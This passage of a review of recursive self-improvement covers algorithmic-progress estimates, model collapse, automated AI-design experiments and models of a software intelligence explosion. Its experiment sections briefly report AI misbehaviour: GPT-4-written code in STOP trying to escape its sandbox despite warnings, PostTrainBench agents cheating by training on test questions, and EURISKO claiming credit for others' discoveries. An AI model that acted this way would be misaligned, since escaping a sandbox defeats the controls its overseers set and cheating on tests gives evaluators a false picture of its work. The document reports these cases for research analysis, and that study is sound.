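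Some omissions may make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training, such as fine-tuning a model or giving it better tools. They also treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, which undervalues gains in ability if a single brilliant researcher can do things that no number of mediocre ones can.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

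Perhaps the most serious doubt is whether all the efficiency gains came from better ideas. Ho and others had earlier estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which inventions were responsible.

Gundlach and colleagues began with a small Transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones. Most of the modern components individually saved less than half the compute. Combining all the improvements they tested, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, made training 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with generous allowances for inventions they did not test,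 they could account for less than a 100-fold gain at this scale.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained networks of different sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. When they extended the trend to 2023 compute levels, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers was worth about 352-fold. Correcting the rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more training text was worth another 3.7-fold at that scale. They put the total gain at 3,360-fold, and these two changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

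A Transformer's advantage over an LSTM therefore grows as companies build larger systems, even if nobody invents anything new. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same extra technique, mixture of experts. The technique makes each one exactly twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer of the same size, but their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year.

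This matters for r because researchers get credit for gains that came from more compute. A 22,000-fold gain is 14.4 doublings, while a 100-fold gain is 6.6. An r of 1.9 based on the larger gain would fall below 0.9 if based on the smaller one.

That calculation probably goes too far for a future explosion, which would start with today's enormous stock of chips, so gains that appear only at large scale would already be available. But AI researchers might not be able to keep finding such gains without ever larger training runs. The calculation also overlaps with Ho and Whitfill's correction for compute, so applying both in full might count the same problem twice.

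Gundlach and colleagues' figures are uncertain too. Their largest network had only 29 million weights, so the totals for 2023 depend on a very long extrapolation. A small change in the LSTM's trend would alter those totals a lot. Researchers have also spent far more time learning how to train large Transformers than large LSTMs. The study did not test better training data, and it covered inventions only up to 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

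Hernandez and Brown's method is less exposed to this problem, because AlexNet's accuracy is a modest target that a new design must reach with little compute. Their doubling time of 16 months may therefore be a better guide to progress with a fixed number of chips than Erdil and Besiroglu's nine months. If r is 1.4 with a doubling time of nine months, it is about 0.8 with a doubling time of 16 months.

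Newer data have not settled whether gains in compute efficiency depend on scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models across many tests to find later ones that match earlier ones with less compute, but it starts from too few models of different sizes to answer the question.

Ho and Whitfill think more statistics of this kind will add little, and that the best next step is to run experiments. For example, a company could randomly assign its researchers different compute budgets and compare how much each group discovers. Researchers could also test how often improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones, but only a handful of companies have enough chips to do this at the largest scale.

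## From 2015: improvement by systems that do not edit themselves

In 2015 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, published a short post called *Self-improvement without self-modification*. He pointed out that an AI does not need access to its own code to improve, because it can build other AIs to do the work. Even if its programmers made it averse to changing its own code, it would still have a reason to look for another way to become more capable, since that would help it achieve its goals.

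Armstrong still had a single AI in mind, but Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, described how AI could improve without one. He observed that AI research consists of tasks that developers can automate like any others. Many specialised systems could share the work, with people doing less and less of it, and the technology as a whole would improve faster and faster. Drexler contrasted this with "self-improvement internal to opaque, unitary agents", which he thought had no natural role in the process. He argued that any technique that let an AI improve itself would be useful to ordinary developers first, so it would speed up their research before a self-transforming AI mattered. He did not think this made an intelligence explosion less likely, and he called automated research the most direct path to one.

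### One round of the loop

With neural networks, one round might go like this:

1. A trained model with frozen weights reads the existing research code and past results. It then proposes a change to the network's design, the training data or the training program.
2. The model trains small networks with and without the change, and compares their errors on examples that neither network has seen.
3. It keeps the changes that help and drops the others.
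4. The improved program trains a large successor. Gradient descent sets the successor's weights, starting from random numbers.
5. If the successor is better at AI research, it takes over the job of proposing changes.

Neither the first model nor its successor reads or edits its own weights. People can carry out any of these steps, and the loop speeds up as they automate more of them. The last step makes the process recursive, and Jasper Snoek's search program lacked it when it tuned a CIFAR-10 network.

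A neural network's weights are like compiled code. Programmers usually improve a program by editing its readable source code and compiling it again, rather than by editing the machine instructions that the compiler produced. A neural network's source code is the code that defines its design, collects its data, trains it and runs it afterwards. Training is like compiling, and it produces the weights. A model that can write good programs can therefore work on its successor's source code without understanding any of the weights.

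Training a large network differs from compiling a program in two important ways. It takes weeks or months rather than seconds or minutes, and nobody can tell from the code exactly what the network will be able to do, whereas a compiled program does what its source code says.

*AI self-improvement is possible* (2023) lists five ways in which one system can manage a network:

| What the system controls | Example |
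|---|---|
| Training settings | Choosing the step size or the overall design |
| Connections between parts | Sending each input to a suitable specialist network |
| Training targets | Training a small network to copy a larger one's output probabilities |
| Weights | Using a second network to write the first one's weights |
| Tools | Letting the network search a database or run programs |

Only one of the five ways involves writing weights directly, and according to the essay, this was difficult to get working well. Adjusting training settings was also difficult, and networks that did this had so far done no better than a standard method based on simple formulas.

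The research agenda *Supervising AIs Improving AIs* describes AIs that could keep seeking out better training data and use it to train themselves or their successors. It tentatively suggests that this is riskier than improving the training algorithm, because current models get most of their behaviour from their data. New data may therefore be more likely than a new algorithm to change a model's aims.

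### The price of a successor

Some sceptics accept that AI can help build better AI, but doubt that the process could run away under deep learning. One reason is that a network, unlike a seed AI, has no separate parts it could replace one at a time. By the time an AI could take apart a network as complicated as itself, it might already be dangerous for other reasons.

This is a good argument against a seed AI made from a neural network. It does not affect the loop described above, but it means most large improvements have to wait for a new training run, which is slow and expensive. A search that takes 3,000 serious tests of new designs, at $2 million each, would cost $6 billion before anyone trains the final system. If each generation also takes months to train, a takeoff within hours or days is hard to imagine.

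Engineers can make some improvements without waiting, however. They can store a model's weights with fewer digits, or remove the weights that contribute least, to run more copies on the same chips. They can also give a model better instructions or tools. An AI could do all of this for itself in a day, although these gains may run out quickly. Small experiments can also rule out many bad designs with little computation, if what works in a small network works in a large one.

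Sceptics also expect poor returns. A language model's prediction error falls with compute much as ImageNet error did, so each further gain of the same size takes several times more compute than the last. Better methods may not remove this pattern, just as no method that sorts a list by comparing pairs of items can use fewer than a known minimum number of comparisons. If halving the error takes 512 times more compute, a method 1,000 times more efficient cuts the error by only a little more than half.

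But even if the resources needed for research must still grow along the same curve, an AI that cut them by a factor of 1,000 would change the situation enormously. Large energy savings also look possible, since the human brain runs on only about 20 watts.

Deep learning should have made people less confident of a very fast takeoff. In 2008 Yudkowsky said the biggest reason to expect one, though not the only one, was recursive self-improvement, by which he meant an AI rewriting its own thinking. Neural networks made that kind of rewriting look much harder, yet many people went on expecting an equally sudden takeoff. One defence is that a neural network might design a different kind of successor that could rewrite itself. That is possible, but it is a new claim that needs its own evidence.

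An AI might also refuse to build a successor because it could not be sure the successor would share its goals. Its refusal would slow the self-improvement loop only if the AI had such goals and could act on them. At an AI company, people decide whether to train the next model and do not need the current model's consent.

### When models learn from their own output

The loop also needs a way to separate good changes from bad ones. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and feeds it back until it becomes a howl.

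In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described a similar effect in AI training, "model collapse", in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose information about the original data. They found it in simple statistical models, language models and image generators. Variety disappeared quickly, starting with the rarest cases.

To see why, imagine a model that describes birds, and suppose 1 percent of its descriptions are of kingfishers. If it writes 100 descriptions to train its successor, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions a kingfisher. The successor would then never describe one, so no later generation could learn about them either. If the first model instead happened to describe three, the successor would describe kingfishers too often. Later generations could reverse that error, but they could not recover a bird that had disappeared from the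 descriptions.

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, offers a proof that collapse of this kind is inevitable under certain conditions. In each generation, the next model learns to imitate a mixture:

training data = α × outside data + (1 − α) × the current model's output

Here α (alpha) is the share of fresh data from the outside world. The result depends on what happens to it:

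- **α stays above zero.** A perfect learner gets closer and closer to the truth. If α is 0.1, only about a tenth of the original discrepancy is left after 22 generations.
- **α is zero.** Each model learns from a limited sample of the last one's output, so variety shrinks until the models produce only a few kinds of output.
- **α falls towards zero.** The outside data pull each model back towards the truth, but this pull fades. Small random errors then build up and the models drift.

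Suppose each generation adds a random error with a typical size of 1 to a single number, such as the average length of the model's sentences. With no outside data, the typical drift from the true value is 10 after 100 generations and keeps growing. With α at 0.1, it levels off at about 2.3.

Zenil argues that several models learning from one another would collapse too, though perhaps more slowly. The paper concludes that a singularity is not near unless AI adopts symbolic methods.

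The proof is little help in predicting how fast real models degrade. In the bird example, the chance that two random descriptions are of different birds falls by an average of 1 percent per generation, so it halves in about 69 generations. If each model wrote a billion descriptions, halving would take almost 700 million generations. Real models degrade much faster than that because they also imitate imperfectly.

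A more serious problem is the condition that α falls to zero. Zenil treats this as part of what a singularity means, arguing that an autonomous system must eventually rely mostly on its own output. But an AI can work without people and still learn from the outside world. The proof also assumes that each model imitates its predecessor's output, including the mistakes, whereas AI companies often check the output before training a new model on it.

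### Learning from code, proofs and experiments

Suppose a model answers a programming problem correctly 20 percent of the time. It writes 100 answers, and its successor trains only on those that pass a set of tests. Although the model wrote all the training data, the tests determined which answers were included, so the successor is not imitating its predecessor and the theorem does not apply.

Zenil accepts this exception when an executable formal environment, such as a game or a compiler, determines which answers are correct. For open-ended work, Zenil objects that no perfect checker exists and that models will exploit an imperfect one. The damage depends on the kind of mistake the checker makes. The table shows the share of correct answers after each round, assuming that every successor exactly reproduces the mix of answers that passed the checker.

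| Rounds of checking | Perfect checker | Passes a random 1 in 20 wrong answers | Always passes the same 1 in 20 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 100% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 100% | 99% | 83% |
| 3 | 100% | 99.95% | 83% |

In both of the imperfect cases, 20 right answers and 4 wrong ones pass the first round. If the tests err at random, the wrong answers almost disappear in later rounds, because one that passed once will probably fail the next time. If the tests have a fixed blind spot, the same kind of wrong answer keeps passing, and the problem can get worse if training rewards passing the tests and exploiting the blind spot is easier than finding a real solution. One of EURISKO's heuristics exploited this kind of blind spot by adding its own name to other heuristics' discoveries.

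Salvaggio describes a method AI companies use for this, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It strengthens whatever patterns of text lead a model to answers that a program can check. Salvaggio credits it with much of the recent improvement in coding and mathematics, but doubts that progress on such tasks will carry over to everything else a self-improving system needs.

Mathematical proofs are an especially favourable case, because a sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs. A model could write millions of attempts, keep the valid ones and learn from them without any new human text. But the checker does not measure whether a theorem is worth proving. The model might also keep practising the same few easy methods, so the variety of its proofs could shrink even as its accuracy rises. New and harder problems would help prevent this.

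AI research depends mostly on experiments. When a model tests a new training program, the result depends on how well the trained network predicts real examples, not on the model's own assessment of the idea. Each experiment therefore brings in outside information even if people have stopped writing anything new. Zenil later narrowed the argument in a similar way, accepting that a system could be highly autonomous while constantly seeking outside evidence, and applying the warning to loops that become increasingly self-referential.

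Collapse is also avoidable in ordinary training. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, part of a course on training language models, calls it "an outdated worry" and says it mostly affects single models trained on their own unfiltered output. Developers avoid it by mixing in human data, using several different models as teachers, removing duplicates and discarding poor examples.

Some research decisions still have no quick test, such as which question to study or when to abandon an idea. Salvaggio reports an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents worked on questions from unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents designed and ran their own studies, and the researchers graded them. The agents managed the engineering but otherwise did badly, often continuing with approaches that had plainly failed. Their poor judgement is a real obstacle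 to closing the loop, but a later model with better judgement could do the same work with its weights frozen.

### Which "self" improves?

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement means. If it is one trained network, nothing in this loop improves itself. If it is an AI company, including its staff, chips, code and models, self-improvement is nothing new, since companies have always used their products to make better ones. Runaway progress depends on whether the gains last from one generation to the next.

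Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, doubts that they will. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), an essay in his newsletter, he agrees that models are becoming central to AI development, but expects friction to keep progress closer to a straight line than an exponential. He gives three reasons:

- **Narrow targets.** AI agents are good at improving one number, such as a network's prediction error. The best researchers have to make many ideas work together, and a model with a lower error is not always more useful.
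- **Crowding.** A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks for agents every day. Agents based on the same model also tend to try the same things.
- **Budgets.** People decide who gets the chips, and they are unlikely to hand over billions of dollars' worth for AI systems to use unsupervised.

Narrow targets are a serious problem for the loop because a model can score higher on every test without getting better at research. If AI systems can assign the tasks themselves, it matters less how many a person can think of, though the similarity of the tasks would still be a problem. Budgets depend on results, so a company that saw AI systems outperforming its own researchers would have a strong incentive to give those systems more chips.

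Lambert's earlier essay, Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025), had suggested checking how companies divide their compute. If research fed back on itself so strongly, they would spend more of it on research and less on serving customers. He noted that Meta used only 16,000 of its 400,000 chips to train Llama 3. The comparison is worth repeating, but one training run is only part of a research budget, and a company may need income from customers to pay for its research.

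A reader of that essay replied that forecasts of an explosion are about AIs that beat humans at all of AI research, including the messy parts. The reader expected AIs that automated only the programming to make research perhaps three times faster, and AIs that could also do everything else to speed it up much more. If so, the frictions Lambert describes may delay an explosion without preventing it. But the reader assumes that AI will eventually master all of the research, and Lambert's examples are reasons to think this could take a long time.

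The need to train successors limits how fast the loop can go. A program that rewrote itself might go through many versions in a day, while a company that takes three months to train each model gets only four generations a year. The loop is also easier to notice and interrupt, because a training run can occupy a large data centre for months. But if each of those four models doubled the pace of research, the pace would be 16 times higher at the end of the year, even though no model had changed its own weights.

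## 2016 to 2026: experiments in automated AI design

Researchers have automated parts of AI design since 2016, first with programs that designed image classifiers and later with language models that rewrote code. Most of these experiments produced better AI systems. For the gains to compound, the program that makes the improvements must also get better at making them, and only a few experiments tested that.

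### Classifiers designed by machines

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google used one neural network to design others. The first network, called the controller, wrote each design as a series of choices, such as the number and size of the pattern detectors in a layer. A program then trained the new network on images from the CIFAR-10 dataset and measured its accuracy on images it had not trained on. This accuracy was the controller's reward, so the controller became more likely to propose designs like those that had scored well.

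The search tested 12,800 designs and used 800 chips for 28 days. Its best network had an error rate of 3.65 percent, slightly worse than the 3.46 percent of the best human design that Zoph and Le listed. A year later, they and two colleagues searched with much less computation by looking for a good small block on CIFAR-10 and stacking copies of it into a larger network for ImageNet, called NASNet. The search took four days on 500 chips, and the resulting network had a top-1 accuracy of 82.7 percent. It was 1.2 points more accurate than the best human design they knew of and needed 28 percent fewer calculations.

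In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar tested how much the search method contributed by trying random designs from the options searched by DARTS, a leading method, and keeping the best. Their networks had an average error of 2.85 percent on CIFAR-10, against about 2.8 percent for DARTS. People had already limited the options to blocks resembling designs that worked, so even a random choice was usually decent. Much of the credit for the earlier gains therefore belongs to the people who chose the options.

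*AutoML-Zero* (2020), by Esteban Real and colleagues at Google, removed most of these restrictions. The search started with empty programs and changed them at random, using only basic mathematical operations. It kept the programs that learned well from data and made new ones by changing copies of them. This process produced small neural networks trained by gradient descent, and then added known refinements, such as averaging the weights from different points in training. In tests of telling two CIFAR-10 classes apart, the best program was right about 84 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for a simple network designed by hand. This is impressive for a search that started with empty programs, but it mostly recovered methods that people had known for years.

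None of these gains compounded, because the search program stayed the same and a better classifier did not improve it, as with Snoek's earlier search for training settings. Zoph and Le's controller learned during a search, but it could not change the options, the reward or how it learned. Repeating the whole search from the beginning would have taken just as long and found networks of about the same quality.

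### STOP: a program that improves its own scaffolding

Language models made a different kind of experiment possible, because a model that writes code can also work on the program that runs the search. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, applied this to scaffolding, the ordinary program that decides what to ask a language model, how often to ask and which answers to keep. STOP works as follows:

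1. People write a simple "improver". Given any program and a way of scoring it, the improver asks GPT-4 for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score.
2. People also write a way of scoring improvers, which is the average score of the programs an improver produces on some practice tasks.
3. The improver then receives its own code as the program to improve.
4. The result becomes the new improver, and the process repeats.

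In symbols, the improver after round t is

I(t) = I(t−1) applied to [u, I(t−1), L]

where u is the score for improvers and L is the language model. The model's weights never change.

GPT-4 rewrote the improver to use several well-known search strategies, such as keeping a list of the best attempts and building on each of them. Average performance on the practice task, finding a hidden pattern in noisy data, rose over the first few rounds. Zelikman and colleagues then tested one of the improved versions on five new tasks, and it beat the original on all of them. The score rose from 21 to 75 percent on one kind of logic puzzle, but only from 20.6 to 22.1 percent on a problem about assigning facilities to locations.

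The improver therefore got better at improving other programs, but this depended on the language model it used. With the weaker GPT-3.5, average performance fell from round to round, and only 3 of 25 runs gained at least 3 percent. Getting better at improving other programs also does not necessarily make an improver better at improving itself. Zelikman and colleagues did not think STOP's scaffolding was better than what experts could build by hand, and they declined to call it full recursive self-improvement because the language model stayed the same.

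Automatic scoring caused trouble here, as it had in EURISKO. One version of the code returned its predictions in an unexpected format, and the scoring program gave it an accuracy of over 1,000 percent. In another test, GPT-4 wrote 10,000 new versions of the improver, and 0.42 percent of them tried to run code outside a restricted environment called a "sandbox". Explicitly warning GPT-4 against this did not reduce the rate.

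### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Gödel machine of 2003 would change its code only after proving that the change was an improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The system starts with one simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. In each round, an agent edits its own code to produce a new agent, which then attempts real programming problems. Any new agent that can still edit code joins an archive of possible parents, even if it scored badly.

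The system chooses parents at random, giving each one a weight that depends on the share of problems it solves (s) and how many working offspring it already has (n):

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + n)

An agent that solves half the problems is initially about ten times as likely to be chosen as a parent as one that solves a fifth of them. Once the stronger agent has nine working offspring, the two are about equally likely to be chosen. This lets the system return to unpromising agents, which mattered because the best agent's ancestors include two that scored worse than their own parents.

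After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved had risen from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of faults in real software projects. The best open-source agent designed by people solved 51 percent of the same problems. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The new agents could view part of a file instead of all of it, replace a few words without rewriting the rest, and make several attempts at a problem before choosing the best. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

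Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, so the improver stayed fixed. It reached 39 percent on SWE-bench, 11 points below the full system. Letting the improver change therefore accounted for more than a third of the full system's gain. In the full system, 51 percent of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 33 percent in the fixed version, which is some direct evidence that the later agents were better at editing agents. The comparison is not quite fair because the fixed version cost less to run, only about $10,000. But its progress had slowed early in the run, so it might not have caught up even with a bigger budget.

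People kept control of how the system chose parents and tested offspring, and the agents could not change either. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, read the records of failed attempts and proposed what to improve next. It could also see SWE-bench's hidden tests, which might have let it suggest changes that merely fitted those tests. Zhang and colleagues inspected the agents and found no sign of this.

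Some of the gains may be specific to one model. The best SWE-bench agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its score rose to 59.5 percent when the team switched it to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the best Polyglot agent, which the system had developed with o3-mini, improved other models' results only slightly. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 36.8 percent of the exercises, compared with 35.6 percent for the original agent.

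### SEAL: a model that writes its own training material

STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine did not change the model's weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model's own writing determines how its weights change. The model reads a short passage and writes notes on what follows from it. A training program adjusts the weights using the passage and the notes, and the adjusted model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

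A second loop trains the model to write more useful notes. The model writes five sets of notes for each passage, and the training program reinforces whichever set led to the best answers. The table shows how many questions a model with 7 billion weights answered correctly after studying one passage in different ways.

| What the model trained on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
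| The passage and its own notes, before learning to write them | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own notes, after learning to write them | 47.0% |

Learning to write notes increased their advantage over training on the passage alone from 6.2 points to 13.5. In this sense SEAL improved its own ability to learn, but most of the improvement came in the first two rounds. The training program used the adjusted model only to score the notes, then restored the earlier weights before reinforcing the best set. What the model had learned from one passage therefore did not help it write better notes about the next.

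The method is slow because the program must train and test a model to score each set of notes, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round with 50 passages requires 250 of these tests, which take two to three hours if run one at a time. When Zweiger and colleagues had the model learn passages one after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

SEAL also learned to choose training settings and ways of varying the examples for visual puzzles. Its choices worked in 29 of 40 attempts, compared with 8 of 40 before it had practised, though settings chosen by people solved every puzzle. The team tested it on only eight puzzles, all selected because the model could solve them with the right settings. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a system could in principle write any program to update itself. SEAL can choose only its data and settings, and people wrote the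 rule that turns them into new weights.

### AlphaEvolve and the cost of training its own model

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, has made useful improvements to AI development at Google. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to the same problem. Google's language model Gemini proposes changes to the programs, and AlphaEvolve tests the results with an automatic evaluator and keeps the best. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a human programmer supplies the instructions, the initial code and the evaluator.

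AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up the large matrix multiplications used in training Gemini. This made the multiplications 23 percent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. A frozen model had helped speed up the training of its successors, as in the loop Drexler and others had described.

The gain is small because most of the training time is spent on other things. A 23 percent speed-up cuts running time by about 19 percent, so if the total fell by 1 percent, this code must have accounted for about 5 percent of the training time. Even making it infinitely fast would have saved no more than that. In a three-month training run, 1 percent is about a day, and halving the time would take 69 successive savings of that size. DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said that the feedback loop took months.

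AlphaEvolve has also designed probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity to detect misuse or other problems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve started from a simple design and closed about half of the gap in test error between that design and the best possible one. Between runs, people looked for reasons why a probe did well on the score AlphaEvolve was optimising but less well on new data, then corrected the set-up.

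*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that mathematicians using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which goals and constraints would guide it to valid solutions. Each new problem needs its own evaluator, and solving problems does not make AlphaEvolve better at writing evaluators.

### Agents that train models and write papers

PostTrainBench, a test released in 2026, measures a larger part of the loop. It gives an AI agent one chip, ten hours and a small language model that has learned only to predict text. The agent must collect data, write the training code and train the model to do well on a particular test, such as one in mathematics or programming. Changing another model's weights is closer to building a successor than editing scaffolding is.

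In the results published that March, the best agent's models scored 23.2 percent on average, compared with 51.1 percent for the versions trained by the small models' own developers. The developers had far more time and compute, so the gap does not show that the agents were worse researchers. In one case, an agent trained a small Google model to choose the right software tools 89 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for Google's own version. But agents also cheated, for example by training on the test questions or handing in a model that someone else had already trained. Newer agents will probably score higher. Even a perfect score would not show whether the process can compound, because the agent doing the work does not change and the models it trains are too small to replace it.

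Also in March 2026, *Nature* published a paper by Lu and colleagues on The AI Scientist, a system that thinks of a machine learning research idea, writes and runs the experiments, and describes the results in a paper. The team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a leading conference, with the organisers' agreement. Human reviewers scored one high enough for acceptance, and the team then withdrew it as planned. Chan and colleagues call this "an early proof of concept".

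The workshop accepted about 70 percent of submissions, and two of the system's three papers fell short of acceptance. Reviewers judge whether a paper is sound and interesting, not whether its findings help anyone build better AI. The system did not use its results to improve itself. Its papers got better when the team used newer language models built by other people.

### Hyperagents: making the improver editable

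The Darwin Gödel Machine relied on the fact that editing an agent is a programming task, so an agent that programs better may also be better at improving agents. Getting better at writing poetry would not have the same effect. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, puts the agent that does the task and the agent that proposes improvements into a single program. The second agent can rewrite any part of that program, including its own instructions for making improvements. The underlying language models stay the same.

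The system worked on two tasks at once. In one, it predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, it wrote the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot and was scored on how well the robot then moved. After 100 rounds, the system predicted 71 percent of the conference decisions correctly, compared with 63 percent for an existing hand-built reviewer. The system had started at zero only because its first answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning to use the right one.

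The improving agent also changed how it worked. It wrote code to record each generation's scores, and began keeping notes on what had worked, what had failed and what to try next. In one note, it wrote that an earlier change had made the reviewer far too lenient, and set out stricter rules for the next version.

To find out whether this had made it a better improver, Zhang and colleagues moved it to a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. They measured how much the best new agent had gained after 50 rounds, and did not let the improver change during the test. They repeated each test five times and took the median:

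| What they moved to the new task | Gain in accuracy after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing: both agents in their original form | 0 points |
| Only the agent that does the task | 10 points |
| Only the agent that makes improvements | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

This is strong evidence that the improver itself got better, and that the improvement carried over to a task it had never seen. However, the 62 points exaggerate the advantage, because the agents again scored zero at the start by answering in the wrong format. An improver that fixes the format quickly gets a large early gain.

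A second experiment let the improver keep changing for 200 rounds. The system reached 64 percent accuracy when it started with the experienced improver and 61 percent when it started from scratch, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Experience may therefore have helped the system reach its limit sooner without raising the limit much. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. Humans controlled the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents.

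### Better agents and better improvers

A large improvement to an AI system can have no effect on later improvements. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It*, published in November 2026, therefore distinguishes producing stronger agents from producing stronger improvers. Its test for a stronger improver gives the original and revised versions the same starting system and budget, and checks whether the revised version achieves a larger gain. Researchers should report the resources used for the revision separately, since a slightly better improver may not be worth a large amount of resources.

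According to the survey, an agent's own score is not enough to judge its potential for further improvement. Research on a system called HGM found that agents with high scores do not always have the most successful descendants. For example, an agent might add a trick that helps with the current test but makes its code harder to change.

Neural architecture search, AutoML-Zero, AlphaEvolve, PostTrainBench and The AI Scientist have produced better systems or useful research, but by this standard they have not shown that the improver got better. The table lists the experiments that compared an original improver with a revised one, including two described in the survey, MetaRSI-v1 and AIDE². Some of the comparisons used unequal budgets.

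| Experiment | Measure | Original improver | Revised improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | Score on new logic puzzles | 21% | 75% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench problems solved after 80 rounds | 39% | 50% |
| SEAL | Questions answered after reading one passage | 40% | 47% |
| Hyperagents | Accuracy on a new task after 50 rounds | 0% | 63% |
| Hyperagents, improvers free to keep changing | Accuracy on a new task after 200 rounds | 61% | 64% |
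| MetaRSI-v1 | Points gained over five periods | 20.7 | 26.2 |
| AIDE² | Research score after 50 steps | 0.78 | 0.78 |

AIDE² rewrites AI research agents. In one experiment, its researchers replaced the original improver with an agent that AIDE² had produced. The two improvers achieved nearly the same results over three runs each. The experiment was therefore inconclusive, though it suggests that better research agents are not always better at improving research agents.

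MetaRSI-v1 can revise its policies for changing its data, scaffolding and model. It comes closest to testing whether gains compound, because it compared the revised improver with the original over five periods. The revised improver gained 7.2 points in the second period and the original gained 4.9, a difference of 47 percent. Over all five periods, the difference was 27 percent. Both improvers' gains shrank from one period to the next.

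An intelligence explosion would instead require each period to bring larger gains or take less time. Shrinking gains do not rule one out, since scores can flatten near a ceiling, as they did on ImageNet. But in these experiments so far, the improvers have got better once or a few times, with no sign that each improvement made the next one come faster.

The unchanging language model is one likely reason. Better scaffolding helps a model use the abilities it already has, which limits the possible gains. The Darwin Gödel Machine offers limited evidence of what could happen if the model improved too. On SWE-bench, switching from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet took the original agent from 20 to 19 percent, but added almost 10 points to the score of the agent that the system had developed. In this case, better scaffolding made a better model more useful. However, training the model was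 not part of the loop, and the team had to wait for Anthropic to do it.

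## 2025 and 2026: models of a software-driven explosion

No experiment has yet let AI systems do all the work of designing and training their successors. Several researchers have built mathematical models of what would happen if they did. Most of these models describe a software-driven explosion, in which AI improves through better algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. New chip factories take years to build, but a company can use a better AI system for research almost as soon as it exists.

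Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the basic argument in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of very advanced AI. Training a large model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a company that had just trained an AI able to do all AI research could use the same chips to run a huge number of copies.

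Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run enough AI agents to match about 20 million human researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies employ thousands. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and an AI agent produces about 500,000 on a task that would take a human researcher a day. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models. Eth and Davidson warn that the first such AIs might need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. In that case, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people until their efficiency improved.

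### When research effort depends on software

In the Jones model, the growth rate of software efficiency (A) depends on research effort (E):

growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β

As before, λ reflects the benefit of extra effort and β the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Until now, E has grown mainly because companies hired more people and bought more chips. If AI does all the research, E depends on A, because software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Effort is then E = kA, where k is a constant, and the equation becomes

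growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ − β)

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, because every improvement raises the growth rate, and fades if λ is smaller. The threshold is therefore r = 1, where r is λ ÷ β.

The model is simplest if all progress makes AI cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues assume that the same equation also applies to gains in ability, though they call this assumption potentially questionable.

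They then calculate how fast progress would speed up:

1. Ho and Whitfill's estimates average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39.
2. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31. The next doubling therefore takes about 76 percent as long.
3. A tenfold increase in the growth rate takes about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine.
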